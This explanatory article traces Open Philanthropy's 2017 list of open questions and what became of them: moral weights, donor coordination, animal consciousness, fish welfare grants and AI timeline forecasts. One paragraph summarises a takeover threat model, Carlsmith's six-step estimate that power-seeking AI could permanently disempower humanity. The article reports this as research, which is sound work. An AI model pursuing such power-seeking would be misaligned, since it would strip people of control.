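# Open Philanthropy's 2017 list of open questions that could change its grantmaking, and what became of them

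## What did the 2017 post ask, and why did the answers matter for funding?

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaking organisation that tries to do as much good as possible with the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. On 2 March 2017 it published *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, a blog post by staff member Luke Muehlhauser, meant mainly for researchers. Muehlhauser set out problems in ethics, economics and decision theory that he thought could change which causes the organisation funded, and asked readers to point him to work that might help. He grouped the problems under five headings: comparing causes, deciding under different kinds of uncertainty, dividing money between worldviews, coordinating with other donors, and working out which beings count morally.

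### The funder in early 2017

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends evidence-backed charities, mostly in global health. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of both, recounts in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017) that GiveWell opened a research arm in 2011 that could consider any kind of giving. That arm formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and became a separate legal entity only on 1 June 2017, three months after Muehlhauser's post. It recommended grants but did not pay them itself. Karnofsky and Tuna approved the recommendations, and Good Ventures kept the final say over its own money. Research could therefore affect funding only by persuading a handful of people, who might also move money for other reasons, so a budget increase after a study appeared is not by itself evidence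 that the study caused it.

In a December 2017 talk (transcript in GiveWell 2018), Karnofsky described how Open Philanthropy chose causes. Staff looked for problems that were important (a success would help many people a great deal), neglected (few others were working on them) and tractable (they could see some path to success). They then hired a specialist for each cause and accepted that many grants would fail, provided a few large successes made up for the rest. The specialists had a lot of freedom, since only half of the dollars in a portfolio had to go to grants that Karnofsky and Tuna themselves found convincing. Leadership's big decisions were therefore which causes to enter and how much money each should get, and Muehlhauser's questions bear on those decisions.

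In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported over $100 million in recommended grants for 2016, up from under $20 million in 2015. Biosecurity received a little over $21 million, criminal justice reform about $20 million, farm animal welfare about $15 million and risks from advanced AI about $11 million. The total excluded another $50 million for GiveWell's top charities. Karnofsky wanted clearer thinking about how to weigh such different causes before annual giving rose much further, and he set progress on several of Muehlhauser's questions as a major goal for 2017.

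### Why the money went to several causes at once

Each of these causes looked outstanding to people with certain beliefs and poor to people without them. Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs, factual and moral, that favours a certain kind of giving. As an example, he compared bednets with campaigns to get food companies to stop using caged hens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one for a cent. If a hen's year is worth as much as a human's, the campaigns are then 10,000 times as cost-effective as bednets. If a human's year is worth 100 times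 as much as a hen's, they are still 100 times as cost-effective. If hens do not suffer in a way that matters morally, the campaigns do no good.

Karnofsky favoured worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the organisation found highly plausible. A funder that wants only to maximise expected value (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up) seems bound to put everything behind its best guess instead, since even a 1% chance of a 10,000-fold advantage is worth taking. One reason to diversify was diminishing returns. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and that in any of them ten times the money does only twice the good. Putting everything into the best one yields 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while an equal split yields 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky also argued that people with different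 values, bargaining before they knew which of them would be rich, would agree that the rich one should fund everybody's most important causes up to a point. Finally, staff who know many causes can change course if the organisation changes its mind.

Karnofsky conceded that the arithmetic works only if the worldviews have reasonably similar expected value. The hen figures differ from the bednet figures by factors of hundreds or thousands, but once he allowed for doubts about the modelling itself, he tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value. Better answers to the questions on Muehlhauser's list could confirm or overturn that judgment.

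*Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the clearest picture of how much money was at stake. In it, Karnofsky tried to estimate how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning money that the funders save now and spend at the very end. He imagined four developments: a new view of the far future's moral value, a new view of animals, a very large need in a cause such as AI risk or biosecurity, and something nobody had foreseen. He gave each an independent 10% chance of revealing a way to spend billions of dollars that was five times as good as giving to GiveWell's top charities. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Saving the money would therefore do an expected 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much good as giving it to those charities today, even if it did no good in the other 66% of cases. Karnofsky called this estimate very rough, but the difference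 between the highest and lowest defensible levels of giving to those charities could be over $100 million a year.

### Comparing causes

Muehlhauser began with GiveWell, which had to compare charities that save lives with charities that raise incomes. GiveWell asked its staff for ethical judgments and used the median answer. GiveWell's *AMF and Population Ethics* gives the figures from its November 2016 model. The median staff member valued preventing a young child's death at about eight years of healthy life, and one year of healthy life at three years of a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of a person's income. GiveWell treats such a rise as roughly a doubling of income, though strictly it multiplies income by about 2.7. Together, these values make preventing a young child's death worth about 24 person-years of that higher income.

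A donation of $37,391 to the Against Malaria Foundation prevents, on average, the deaths of 4.08 children under five and one older person, whose death the median staff member counted as equal to four young children's. It also raises later incomes by 74.8 units, which count as another 3.12 children's deaths at 24 units per death. The total is 11.2, so by this method the charity achieves the equivalent of saving a child's life for about $3,340, although preventing one actual child's death costs about $9,160. The result depends heavily on the staff's judgments, which were not stable. A year earlier, the median value of a young child's life had been about 35 healthy years instead of eight.

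GiveWell (2017) acknowledged that its moral weights rested on its staff's personal values, compared them with those that governments use, and found that the more standard figures would not change its overall view of how its top charities compared. Two years later, it paid for a survey of about 1,800 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that it had been treating preventing a young child's death as equal to doubling 47 people's consumption for a year, whereas the survey answers implied 143 people by one method and 318 by another. GiveWell shifted its weights towards saving lives, partly because of the survey, but said the shift had no major effect on how it recommended dividing money among charities that year.

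Open Philanthropy's own comparisons were looser. For a grant to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, staff could estimate how many extra dollars its work sent to the global poor and compare that with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Most causes have no such common unit, and Muehlhauser admitted that comparison between them was "very intuitive and heuristic". His example questions included how to compare small, hard-to-measure reductions in catastrophic risk with other grants, and whether well-being rises with the logarithm of income. The second question mattered for funding because, if the logarithmic model holds, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) used this to set the bar for grants that mainly benefit Americans, which was that they should return more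 than $100 for each dollar spent.

### Deciding under different kinds of uncertainty

Muehlhauser's second group of questions starts from five cases, including a fair coin that he was 50% confident would land heads. He was also 50% confident that his friend Matt would come to a party, but he could phone Matt to find out more. He put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI arriving within 20 years, and did not know what he could do to narrow the estimate much. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser would also bet at odds above 85% that chimpanzees are conscious, but he was unclear what he meant by "conscious" and barely knew what would count as evidence.

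The last case is Pascal's mugging, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to benefit trillions of beings. Someone who is 99.99999% sure that the promise is false still gives it a one in ten million chance of being true. Even for one trillion beings, that means an expected 100,000 beings helped for five dollars.

Most people accept that maximising expected value is the right rule for the coin. Muehlhauser doubted that the same procedure would work for AI, chimpanzees and the mugger. He was fairly comfortable with the Bayesian idea that the right set of conditional probabilities can capture all relevant uncertainty, but he worried that choosing a number by introspection in such cases may leave out much of what a person knows. He asked whether a single set of principles could give sensible answers in all five cases, and what to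 do about "cluelessness" over the long-run consequences of a choice.

Karnofsky had faced this problem two months earlier, when he decided how much to recommend for GiveWell's top charities. He tentatively guessed that Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to those charities, which on its own was a reason to cut gifts to them to a minimum. He still recommended $50 million, about the same as the year before. He wanted to spare grantees sudden swings in funding, and he feared that he might be wrong in some basic way whenever unconventional causes looked far better to him. He did not think assigning a probability to that fear was a good way to handle it. A convincing answer to Muehlhauser's second group of questions could have raised or lowered the $50 million.

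### Worldviews and other donors

Muehlhauser added little to Karnofsky's case for worldview diversification, except to say that Open Philanthropy practised it in a rough, intuitive way. He asked whether a formal or semi-formal framework could improve on that, and what the most reasonable approach to moral uncertainty would be. Open Philanthropy did not set out its plan for dividing capital into "buckets" until 2018.

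The fourth group concerns what GiveWell had named the "giver's dilemma". Suppose a charity can use another $1 million, and Alice and Bob are each willing to give all of it. If Alice learns that Bob intends to pay, she does best to spend her million elsewhere. The same is true for Bob, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, which GiveWell published in December 2014, describes the ideal outcome as both being honest and giving $500,000 each. GiveWell had just faced a real version. It thought that SCI, one of its top charities, should raise $6.3 million in all, and a donor who wanted SCI to have more had told GiveWell in confidence that they planned to give it $1 million. SCI would have ended with $6.3 million if GiveWell had fully counted this gift toward its total, and with $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet. GiveWell set the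 target at $6.8 million.

Nobody can strike such a bargain with thousands of small donors. Good Ventures could wait and fill whatever gap remained ("funging"), but then other people's gifts would only save it money. Matching their gifts dollar for dollar would encourage them, but it would also let them decide how much Good Ventures gave. In 2015 it chose "splitting": it paid for the most valuable opportunities in full and took a fixed half share of other good ones. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, an outside critique, objected that Good Ventures was so much larger than the other donors that its fair share was over 80%. GiveWell had admitted that the right split was hard to determine, and Good Ventures dropped the formula in 2016.

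Open Philanthropy also typically avoided providing more than 50% of an organisation's funding, so that grantees would not depend too heavily on one source. Sometimes it gave exactly as much as all other donors combined. Muehlhauser saw that donors could game this practice by giving early to raise the ceiling, or by holding back to make the funding gap look larger. He asked whether the incentives were "highly problematic", and how two funders of similar size should negotiate over a project that both would support. The limit was not strict, as Open Philanthropy's grant to the Alliance for Safety and Justice, a criminal justice group, made up 54% of that group's income in 2016.

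### Which beings count

Muehlhauser's last group contains two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which beings are moral patients, meaning their interests matter for their own sake. The second is how much moral weight each should get, which Muehlhauser described as how to weigh the death or suffering of one kind of animal against that of another. In the hen calculation, the answer to the first determines whether the campaigns achieve anything, and the answer to the second determines whether they beat bednets by a factor of 100 or 10,000. Karnofsky could imagine finding billions of dollars' worth of work for animals that he would prefer to GiveWell's top charities, though he did not expect to. Muehlhauser was already writing a report on moral patienthood, which appeared later in 2017, but he warned that his early findings were far from settling the question and that he had not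 addressed moral weight.

### Where AI timelines come in

AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, are not one of the five headings. The main text cites an estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years as an example of uncertainty. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for making AI risk a priority, had already relied partly on a "nontrivial probability" of transformative AI within 20 years. That December, Karnofsky wrote that if such AI came to look more clearly imminent, there might be billions of dollars' worth of opportunities to reduce the risk.

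Two years after Muehlhauser's post, the organisation said that its choice of causes depended on this belief. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky (2019) announced a new research function, "worldview investigations", to test debatable views that played a key role in that choice. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial likelihood of arriving by 2036, which restated the 2016 forecast with a specific date. He said that changing the organisation's mind, or its critics', would be a major benefit of the work. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reported that staff had three write-ups in progress, all on whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades.

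## Which beings count morally, and did the research move money?

In June 2017 Muehlhauser published his own attempt to answer the last group of questions on his list. *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser 2017) surveys what philosophy, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour can contribute to deciding which beings are moral patients. He was not a specialist in any of these fields. The report, which he updated in January 2018, runs to about 140,000 words. He explained that it was so long because researchers barely know which kinds of evidence are relevant, so he had to look at a great many.

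### The consciousness report

Philosophers have proposed many tests of moral patienthood, such as rational agency, the capacity for pleasure and pain, or membership of the human species. Muehlhauser examined only phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. He thought it was perhaps the most widely endorsed test, and it was the one his own values made him most confident about. He defined it by example: dreams, vivid emotions and sensations are conscious, while the release of growth hormone is not. As a teenager he sometimes twisted an ankle during a game and felt nothing until the play ended. The pain he then felt was conscious, but his nervous system's response to the injury in the seconds before probably was not.

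He stated four assumptions without arguing for them. The first was physicalism, the view that physical processes fully explain consciousness. The second was functionalism, the view that anything that processes information in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of. The third was illusionism, the view that experience is real but some of its apparent features are illusions, much as people seem to see a continuous scene although each eye has a blind spot. The fourth was that consciousness has fuzzy boundaries, as life does. He acknowledged that illusionism is an uncommon view, but he was not sure that it implied much about which animals are conscious.

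Muehlhauser could have checked each species against a good theory of consciousness, but he found none of the existing theories satisfying, and they disagree widely. Panpsychists think consciousness is a fundamental feature of reality. The philosopher Michael Tye thinks it requires only a fairly simple kind of representation that is available to affect beliefs and desires, and he concludes that some insects are conscious. "Higher-order" theorists think a creature must represent its own mental states in some way, which would make consciousness rarer. Muehlhauser was more sympathetic to the higher-order view but took simpler accounts seriously.

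Behaviour could not settle which animals are conscious either. Programmers can write many different programs that produce the same output, so Muehlhauser thought an animal could do almost anything with or without experience. Researchers keep finding sophisticated behaviour in more species, including fish that work out their social rank by inference, which is some reason to think consciousness is widespread. But people readily see human feelings in animals, robots and even geometric shapes. Muehlhauser quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a rabbit that learns to fear something while wearing a patch over one eye. When the experimenter moves the patch to the other eye, the rabbit is no longer afraid. Muehlhauser suspected that rabbits' experiences, if they have any, are not just human experiences without the sophisticated reasoning.

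He therefore wrote down probabilities by intuition, then asked himself what had influenced them. He identified four factors: how long ago the species and humans last shared an ancestor, how closely its brain resembles a human one, how sophisticated its behaviour seems, and how much processing power its brain has, measured in neurons. He had no formula for combining them. The table lists his probabilities with his figures for ancestry and neurons. His neuron counts for chimpanzees, cows, trout and crabs are rough guesses. The AlphaGo entry refers to the 2016 version of the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind.

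| | Conscious, as defined by example | Conscious in a way he would morally care about | Last common ancestor with humans | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% | 6.7 million years ago | 28 billion |
| Cows | 75% | 80% | 96.5 million years ago | 10 billion |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% | 311.9 million years ago | 221 million |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% | 453.3 million years ago | 12 million |
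| Common fruit flies | 10% | 25% | 796.6 million years ago | 120,000 |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% | 796.6 million years ago | 100,000 |
| AlphaGo | under 5% | under 5% | none | none |

He gave animals higher probabilities of having consciousness he would morally care about than of having consciousness as defined by his human examples, because he suspected the first category would turn out to be slightly broader.

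Muehlhauser called the numbers "made-up" and said that he did not argue for them in the report. He had no evidence that his judgments about consciousness were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims he made with 70% confidence would prove true. He also guessed that most experts on animal consciousness would find his figures for mammals too low. He published the figures anyway, because people already act as if they held such probabilities when they treat fish differently from rocks, and because a number is easier to argue with. He was "genuinely unsure" whether a funder should act on the figures. He had raised the same difficulty in his March post, using the example of chimpanzees, and had not solved it.

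### The fish grants

Open Philanthropy still acted on one finding. Muehlhauser had some hope of finding a reason to "draw lines" in the evolutionary tree, for instance between animals with and without a cortex, below which the probability of consciousness would drop sharply. He found no compelling place for such a line, except between organisms with and without a nervous system. His estimates therefore decline gradually, and the one for trout is only ten percentage points below the one for chickens. People kill far more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish looked cheap. Months before the report came out, the organisation decided to start looking for fish welfare grants.

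When a reader asked in June 2017 whether the report had changed any grants, Muehlhauser said it had. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had been "on the fence" about fish before his investigation, and that Lewis Bollard, its program officer for farm animal welfare, had since recommended over $1 million in fish grants. This is the clearest evidence that the research affected grantmaking, because it comes from the organisation's own researcher.

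The timing fits his account, since he was recording his probabilities from July 2016 and fish grants followed early the next year. Open Philanthropy's *Compassion in World Farming — Fish Welfare* lists $1,026,253 for that charity in January 2017, and Good Ventures' *Dyrevernalliansen — Fish Welfare (2017)* lists $378,000 in February for a Norwegian group that works with salmon farmers. Open Philanthropy also recommended $317,060 for the Albert Schweitzer Foundation to develop a fish welfare standard for German retailers. The Humane Slaughter Association received $2,528,678 in June for research on farmed fish, crustaceans, octopus and squid, and the Aquaculture Stewardship Council, which certifies fish farms, received $533,036 in November. The five grants total about $4.8 million.

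The grant descriptions give other reasons. Open Philanthropy's *Humane Slaughter Association — Fish, Crustacean, and Cephalopod Welfare* says that fish make up about three quarters of all farmed vertebrates alive at any time, and that no major animal welfare group was known to have a campaign focused on them. According to Good Ventures' *Aquaculture Stewardship Council — Fish Welfare Standard Development*, Bollard began looking into farmed fish in 2016 because of the number of animals affected. These reasons are compatible with Muehlhauser's, since the number of fish matters only if fish might count morally. Fish were attractive to fund because they were numerous and neglected, and Muehlhauser's research seems to have removed a doubt that was holding the funder back. It is impossible to know how much Open Philanthropy would have spent on fish without the report.

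The funding has continued. Eurogroup for Animals, which lobbies the EU, received about $1.19 million in 2021, and Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record, *Eurogroup for Animals — Fish Welfare (2021)*, again cites the number of fish. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $650,000 for farmed fish in India. In February 2026 the organisation, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, announced about $7 million for technology that reduces the suffering of fish during capture and slaughter (Coefficient Giving, 2026). According to *U.S. fund commits $7M for improving fish welfare at capture and slaughter*, from the trade site WeAreAquaculture, Coefficient Giving estimates that farmers reliably stun only 0.5% of the 100 billion farmed fish slaughtered each year.

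### How much each animal counts

Muehlhauser had warned that moral weight could undermine the case for fish grants even if the case for chickens survived. He took up the problem in *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* (2018). He described these notes as brainstorming and did not endorse the views in them. For simplicity, he assumed that only the moment-by-moment character of conscious experience matters.

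The speed of a being's experience might affect its moral weight. If a hummingbird's experience runs three times as fast as a person's, a minute of its pleasure might count as three minutes. Intensity could make a far larger difference. Muehlhauser guessed that he would endure ten seconds of the worst pain he had ever felt to avoid two months of the mildest discomfort, which implies a ratio of roughly 500,000 to one within a single person's life. Unity, meaning how far a creature's experiences belong together, could raise or lower its weight. Dennett gives most animals little weight partly because he thinks their experience is much less unified than a human's. But someone who believes a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness might count that patient about twice.

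Muehlhauser then illustrated the ranges of moral weight that someone with certain intuitions might reach, setting a human at 1 and assuming that the animal is a moral patient at all. The range was 0.0005 to 3.5 for pigs, 0.00005 to 10 for chickens, and 0.00001 to 13 for rainbow trout. A chicken could thus count for anything from one twenty-thousandth of a human to ten humans, a range so wide that it is almost useless to a grantmaker.

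He also warned against multiplying such numbers, because of the "two-envelope" problem. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts as much as a human and that it counts a hundredth as much. In human units, the chicken's expected weight is (1 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505. In chicken units, the human's expected weight is (1 + 100) / 2 = 50.5, which makes a chicken worth about 0.02 humans. The same beliefs give answers that differ 25-fold depending on the unit. *Welfare and moral weights*, a later series of essays, defends human units, arguing that the kinds of welfare people value directly are human ones. As in the example, that choice gives animals more weight.

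### Rethink Priorities' estimates

Most of the later work came from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Its staff had already built a database of 53 possible signs of sentience (the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience) in 18 groups of organisms, mostly invertebrates. Rethink Priorities said that a suggestion in Muehlhauser's report led directly to that project. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Rethink Priorities totalling $315,500 for research on moral patienthood and moral weight, after earlier support in January 2020. Open Philanthropy's reasons, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research*, were that the results might help it compare farm animal grants, choose between causes and update the assumptions behind worldview diversification.

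Fischer (2023) presented the results for 11 farmed species in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an individual can experience. Suppose a chicken's range is a tenth of a human's, and leaving a cage lifts the bird from halfway down the negative part of its range to a quarter of the way down. The gain is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of the distance between a neutral human life and a healthy one. A year of that improvement counts as averting 0.025 DALYs (years of healthy human life lost to illness or death).

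The researchers assumed hedonism (only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter) and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, so the team started from theories of what feelings are for, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. They searched the scientific literature for over 100 traits that might be linked to those functions, and used several models to turn the results into scores on a scale where a human's range is 1. They then adjusted the scores for possible differences in the speed of experience and for the probability that the species is sentient.

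| Species | Median estimate | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
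| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The chicken figure of 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's and a person's experiences can be at a given moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people live much longer. Karnofsky's 2016 calculation had valued a year of a hen's life at either the same as a human's or a hundredth as much, and 0.332 is much closer to equality. Using it in his calculation makes cage-free campaigns about 3,300 times as cost-effective as bednets. The medians for fish are about four to six times lower than the median for chickens, a gap that Rethink Priorities attributed largely to a lack of research. There are so many fish that this gap does not undo the case for fish grants in the way Muehlhauser had feared.

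The estimates assume hedonism, which many people reject. The researchers replied that pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most other theories too, so dropping the assumption might cut the animal estimates by about two-thirds but not much more. They found it implausible that bees outrank salmon, but kept the result because the ranges overlap heavily, they worried about bias towards vertebrates, and they knew of no non-arbitrary correction. They told readers who doubt that an animal is sentient to reduce its figure accordingly, but they thought no good argument supports a probability of sentience below 30% for pigs, chickens, carp and salmon, or below 1% for the invertebrates.

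Rethink Priorities' replies are weaker on the quality of the evidence. The literature review found few cases in which an animal lacks a trait, which suggests that the estimates are too high. The team called this a good objection and did not know how much to discount the estimates. It also recorded each trait only as present or absent, although parental care in a chicken is obviously different from parental care in a human. The team did treat missing data as evidence against sentience, which lowers the estimates. But it would not assume a difference between species without evidence for one, and with so little evidence available, that rule strongly affects the results. The team called its numbers placeholders, though the best available.

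### Good Ventures leaves some causes and reopens one

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few sub-causes, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default would not enter new ones in the near term. The sub-causes it left reportedly included wild animal welfare and all work on invertebrates, including farmed shrimp. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could be moral patients, an area Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore.

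The foundation said it wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in more and had the time and energy to engage with. Moskovitz added that every cause took some of his attention, whatever its budget, and that this was harder to justify where he lacked conviction. His example was funding insect welfare instead of chicken, cow or pig welfare. He thought he could be convinced, but after considering it for a long time he had not been. He did not cite a new finding about insects. The overall farm animal budget stayed the same, so money that would have gone to invertebrates could go to other farm animals.

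The exits hurt Rethink Priorities in particular because Good Ventures had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund, another grantmaker, agreed to support the insect work through 2026.

Open Philanthropy had supported research on digital minds before. Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records $210,552 for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood, and its *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records another $237,931 for the same project at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Both grants came from the AI risk budget.

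On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to funding digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. It gave no reason for the reversal. It played down the practical effect, because it was working more with other donors and expected to find money for the most promising projects either way.

Some of those donors were already active. *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* had announced in May 2025 that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, was working with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures to fund research on AI consciousness and moral status. Longview's *Request for Proposals* opened another round in 2026, with typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and a deadline of 24 July. Longview does not say there whether Good Ventures is contributing. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* reported that Good Ventures "appears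 now open" to the field but listed no grant from it, so it is unclear how much money the reopening has brought. The October announcement also reopened some work on AI policy and a few smaller areas but did not mention invertebrates or wild animals.

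## When might transformative AI arrive, and did the research change AI funding?

Karnofsky wanted the worldview investigations he announced in 2019 to set out the arguments on both sides in public, so that outsiders could criticise beliefs such as the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. Open Philanthropy was still holding funds in reserve until it had thought harder about how to choose causes, so a convincing forecast could have led it to release a lot of money for AI work or to withhold it.

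### Brains, past technologies and economic growth

Joseph Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls joining Open Philanthropy full-time at the beginning of 2019, as the team was starting up. His *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) used four methods to estimate how much computing power it would take to do what a brain does. One method took the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain whose job programmers can already replicate, such as the retina, and scaled it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software. That software might be very hard to create, so the figure alone does not tell us when transformative AI might arrive.

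In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), his colleague Tom Davidson tried to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, while ignoring almost everything people know about AI. He treated AGI as one of many ambitious goals that researchers have pursued. In his model, the chance of success in the next year falls with each year of failure. If it was 1 in 300 when the field began in 1956, it was about 1 in 364 after 64 years without success, which gives a roughly 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Researchers and computing power have multiplied since 1956, so counting those instead of calendar years raises the estimate, and Davidson settled on about 8%.

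Davidson also asked what such AI would do to the economy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* (2024), the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and he thinks growth ten times as fast is plausible by 2100 if AI can replace workers in most jobs. An economy could then use its extra output to build more AI workers, which would produce still more output and inventions. Some of the economists who reviewed his report were sceptical, and Open Philanthropy published their exchanges with him.

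Whether AI would be dangerous is a separate question, which Carlsmith took up in a report on power-seeking AI that he first circulated in 2021. He divided the disaster scenario into six steps. The first was that companies would become able to build powerful planning systems by 2070, and the last was that humanity would lose power for good. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the estimates (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95) to get about 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, called this a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy", his name for the error of splitting a prediction into so many doubtful steps that almost anything looks unlikely. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks AI will probably kill everyone. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his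 estimate to over 10%.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) became the best known of these reports. She asked when an AI developer could afford to train a "transformative model", which she defined as one that would make the world economy grow 20–30% a year instead of 2–3% if people used it wherever it was profitable. Training adjusts a model over a huge number of attempts at a task, and Cotra assumed that the cost of this computation was the main obstacle.

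Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would take, so Cotra used natural processes that had produced human intelligence as "anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists each anchor's median requirement, assuming 2020 methods, and the weight she gave it. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train.

| Anchor | What Cotra based it on | Operations needed | Weight |
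|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like model learning from attempts of up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like model with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Attempts of about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
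| Neural network, long horizon | Attempts of about 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. She gave little weight to the lifetime anchor because human designs are rarely as efficient as nature's. That anchor also implied a substantial chance that existing AI systems would be transformative, and they plainly were not.

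Cotra gave the neural network anchors 65% of the total weight. In these, the computation needed is the amount the model performs per second of experience, times the number of attempts it needs, times the length of each attempt. She took the first number from Carlsmith's work on the brain, adjusted for AI being less efficient, and the second from how existing neural networks learn. The third, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This is a moment for labelling a photograph but could be months for running a scientific project, unless trainers can break the project into short pieces. Cotra called this number her largest source of uncertainty, and it alone can change the estimate of the computation needed by a factor of a billion.

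The rest of the method estimates when a developer could afford the computation. The medium-horizon anchor, for example, requires 3 × 10³⁴ operations. By Cotra's estimate, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the training run would have cost 300,000 trillion dollars. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two years, up to a limit of about 1,000-fold for this anchor, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. On these assumptions, by 2044 the algorithms would have reached their limit and computation would be almost 800 times cheaper, so the run would cost about $390 billion. Cotra expected developers to spend about $1 billion on the largest run in 2025 and to double that every two years, up to 1% of the largest national economy. If the American economy has doubled by 2044, that limit would be a little over $400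 billion, so the run would become affordable at about that time.

Cotra did this with ranges of values for each anchor, then weighted the results and combined them. This gave a chance of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She did not intend the calculation to be definitive. It probably overstated the chances in the first few years, when datasets, testing or regulation could hold developers back, and understated them after several decades, when someone might have found a completely different way to build it.

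### Why the date moved to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for the arrival of transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it arrives by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. This roughly tripled the odds, from 15:85 to 35:65, which implies that she considered what she had learned since 2020 about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

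Her main reason was that she had come to think AI would have to do less to be transformative. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then build AI to do the rest. If people would need ten years to create an AI scientist, help that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year. AI can also be trained to program using short attempts, which favours the anchors that require less computing power.

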